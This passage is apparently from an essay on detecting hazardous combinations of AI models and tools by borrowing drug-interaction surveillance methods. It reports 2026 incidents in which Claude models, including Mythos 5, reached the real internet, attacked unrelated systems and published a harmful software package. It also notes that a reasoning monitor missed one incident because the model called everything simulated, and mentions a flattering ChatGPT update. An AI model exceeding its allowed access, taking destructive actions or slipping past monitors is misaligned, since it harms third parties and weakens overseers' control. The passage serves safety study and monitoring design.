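The proposal would probably not have revealed the 2026 incidents, because it depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and the organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything.

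### Filling in the four groups

The 2026 tests allow a rough attempt at the four-group table that analysts use to screen drug pairs. The two components are an open internet connection and a statement that there is no connection, and the harm is unauthorised access to a real system.

| Present in the test | Known harmful runs of Claude | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection and the statement | 7 | not published |
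| Open connection only | at least 1 | not published |
| Statement only | none found | not published |
| Neither | none found | not published |

The last column is empty. The 141,006 runs in the first search can't fill it, because they include every run in which Claude *could* have reached the internet, and Anthropic has not said how many had an open connection. The search also missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. The single case in the second row is the UK institute's, assuming its instructions did not deny the access it had given.

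Without the total numbers of runs, nobody can tell whether the two components interacted, because the same reports of harm could occur either way. Suppose 10,000 runs had both the false statement and the open connection, and the UK institute's case was one harmful run among 1,000 that had only the open connection. At that rate, the connection alone would produce ten harmful runs among the 10,000. The actual number was seven, so the false statement would seem to have made no difference. If the UK case was one in 100,000, the connection alone would account for only 0.1 harmful runs, and seven would be strong evidence of an interaction.

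Even with better totals, four of the seven harmful runs would not be independent, because they came from the same exercise and involved the same real company. The model also differed between incidents, and dividing the table by model would leave only either one or four harmful runs in each part.

Even the first column is mostly empty for AI products in public use. Companies can record which of their models and tools each customer uses, but they don't publish session counts for each combination. Their logs may also omit tools that run on the customer's computer.

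### How many sessions five reports take

Suppose one in every 100,000 sessions with a certain combination leads to a report. The number of sessions needed to expect five reports is:

5 ÷ (1/100,000) = 500,000

Although 500,000 sessions would produce five reports on average, they would produce two or fewer by chance about one time in eight. Whether five reports would count as a signal under Ω, the measure used for drug pairs, also depends on how many reports the components would produce separately.

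The wait depends on how often people use the combination. Reaching 500,000 sessions takes 25 days at 20,000 sessions a day and almost three years at 500 a day.

Harmful sessions also outnumber reports. If people report one harmful session in ten, about 50 will have occurred by the time the fifth report arrives. If nobody notices the harm, no reports will arrive, however many sessions there are. Anthropic's first search shows the advantage of reading the records directly. At one report per 100,000 sessions, the 141,006 runs it covered would have produced one or two reports. The search found six harmful runs, and no victim had reported any of them.

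### Whether the evidence can arrive in time

New versions appear too quickly for this kind of counting. If a developer replaces a model every 30 days, a combination would need almost 17,000 sessions a day to reach 500,000 before the model changed. Tools change too. If a model and a tool each have three versions in equal use, there are nine combinations, and five reports would average fewer than one per combination.

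Model versions with similar names can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulation of the kind of test that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. If analysts pooled reports on the two versions, as they sometimes do for related drugs, the newer model would look worse than it was and the older one better.

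Replaying old incidents works better, because a developer can test a new version without waiting for new reports. When Anthropic did this, newer models usually held back more often, but not always. Claude Opus 5 held back every time when given Mythos 5's record up to just before the decision to publish harmful software, but it almost never held back when given the research model's record up to just before that model's first attack on an unrelated system. A developer therefore needs to keep a collection of past incidents and test each new version on all of them.

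A model may also behave better or worse in a replay than in real use. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. Replays are also limited to combinations that have already caused an incident.

Voluntary reports miss harm that nobody notices, which is a strong reason to rely on complete records instead. But a person or program still has to read the records correctly. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described everything as simulated, so the monitor also treated it as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Even perfect monitoring by one company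 would not cover work that a user moves to another company's model.

The most serious objection to waiting for five reports is that a single event could be catastrophic. Near misses can provide an earlier warning. In these tests, a near miss would be a run in which a model reached the internet but harmed nobody. If near misses were 100 times as common as reports of harm, it would take about 5,000 sessions to record five near misses, compared with 500,000 for five reports of harm. Honig's terfenadine study likewise measured an early warning sign instead of the harm.

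Near misses can help detect hazardous combinations only if somebody records them. Anthropic's search of 481 million records may have turned up many near misses, but the company said only that it found no other incident as severe. A combination of AI systems might also cause a disaster without any near misses first.

AI developers can withdraw a service much faster than drug companies can withdraw a medicine. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its search for incidents, before it had confirmed any. In April 2025, about a week after users began to complain, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, according to Dai and colleagues. The drug terfenadine stayed on the US market for more than seven years after the first published case involving ketoconazole.

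This speed depends on the developer still controlling the product. The public software library removed Mythos 5's harmful package within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. A developer also cannot recall a model or skill that people have downloaded, just as the maker of terfenadine could not recall tablets already in patients' homes.
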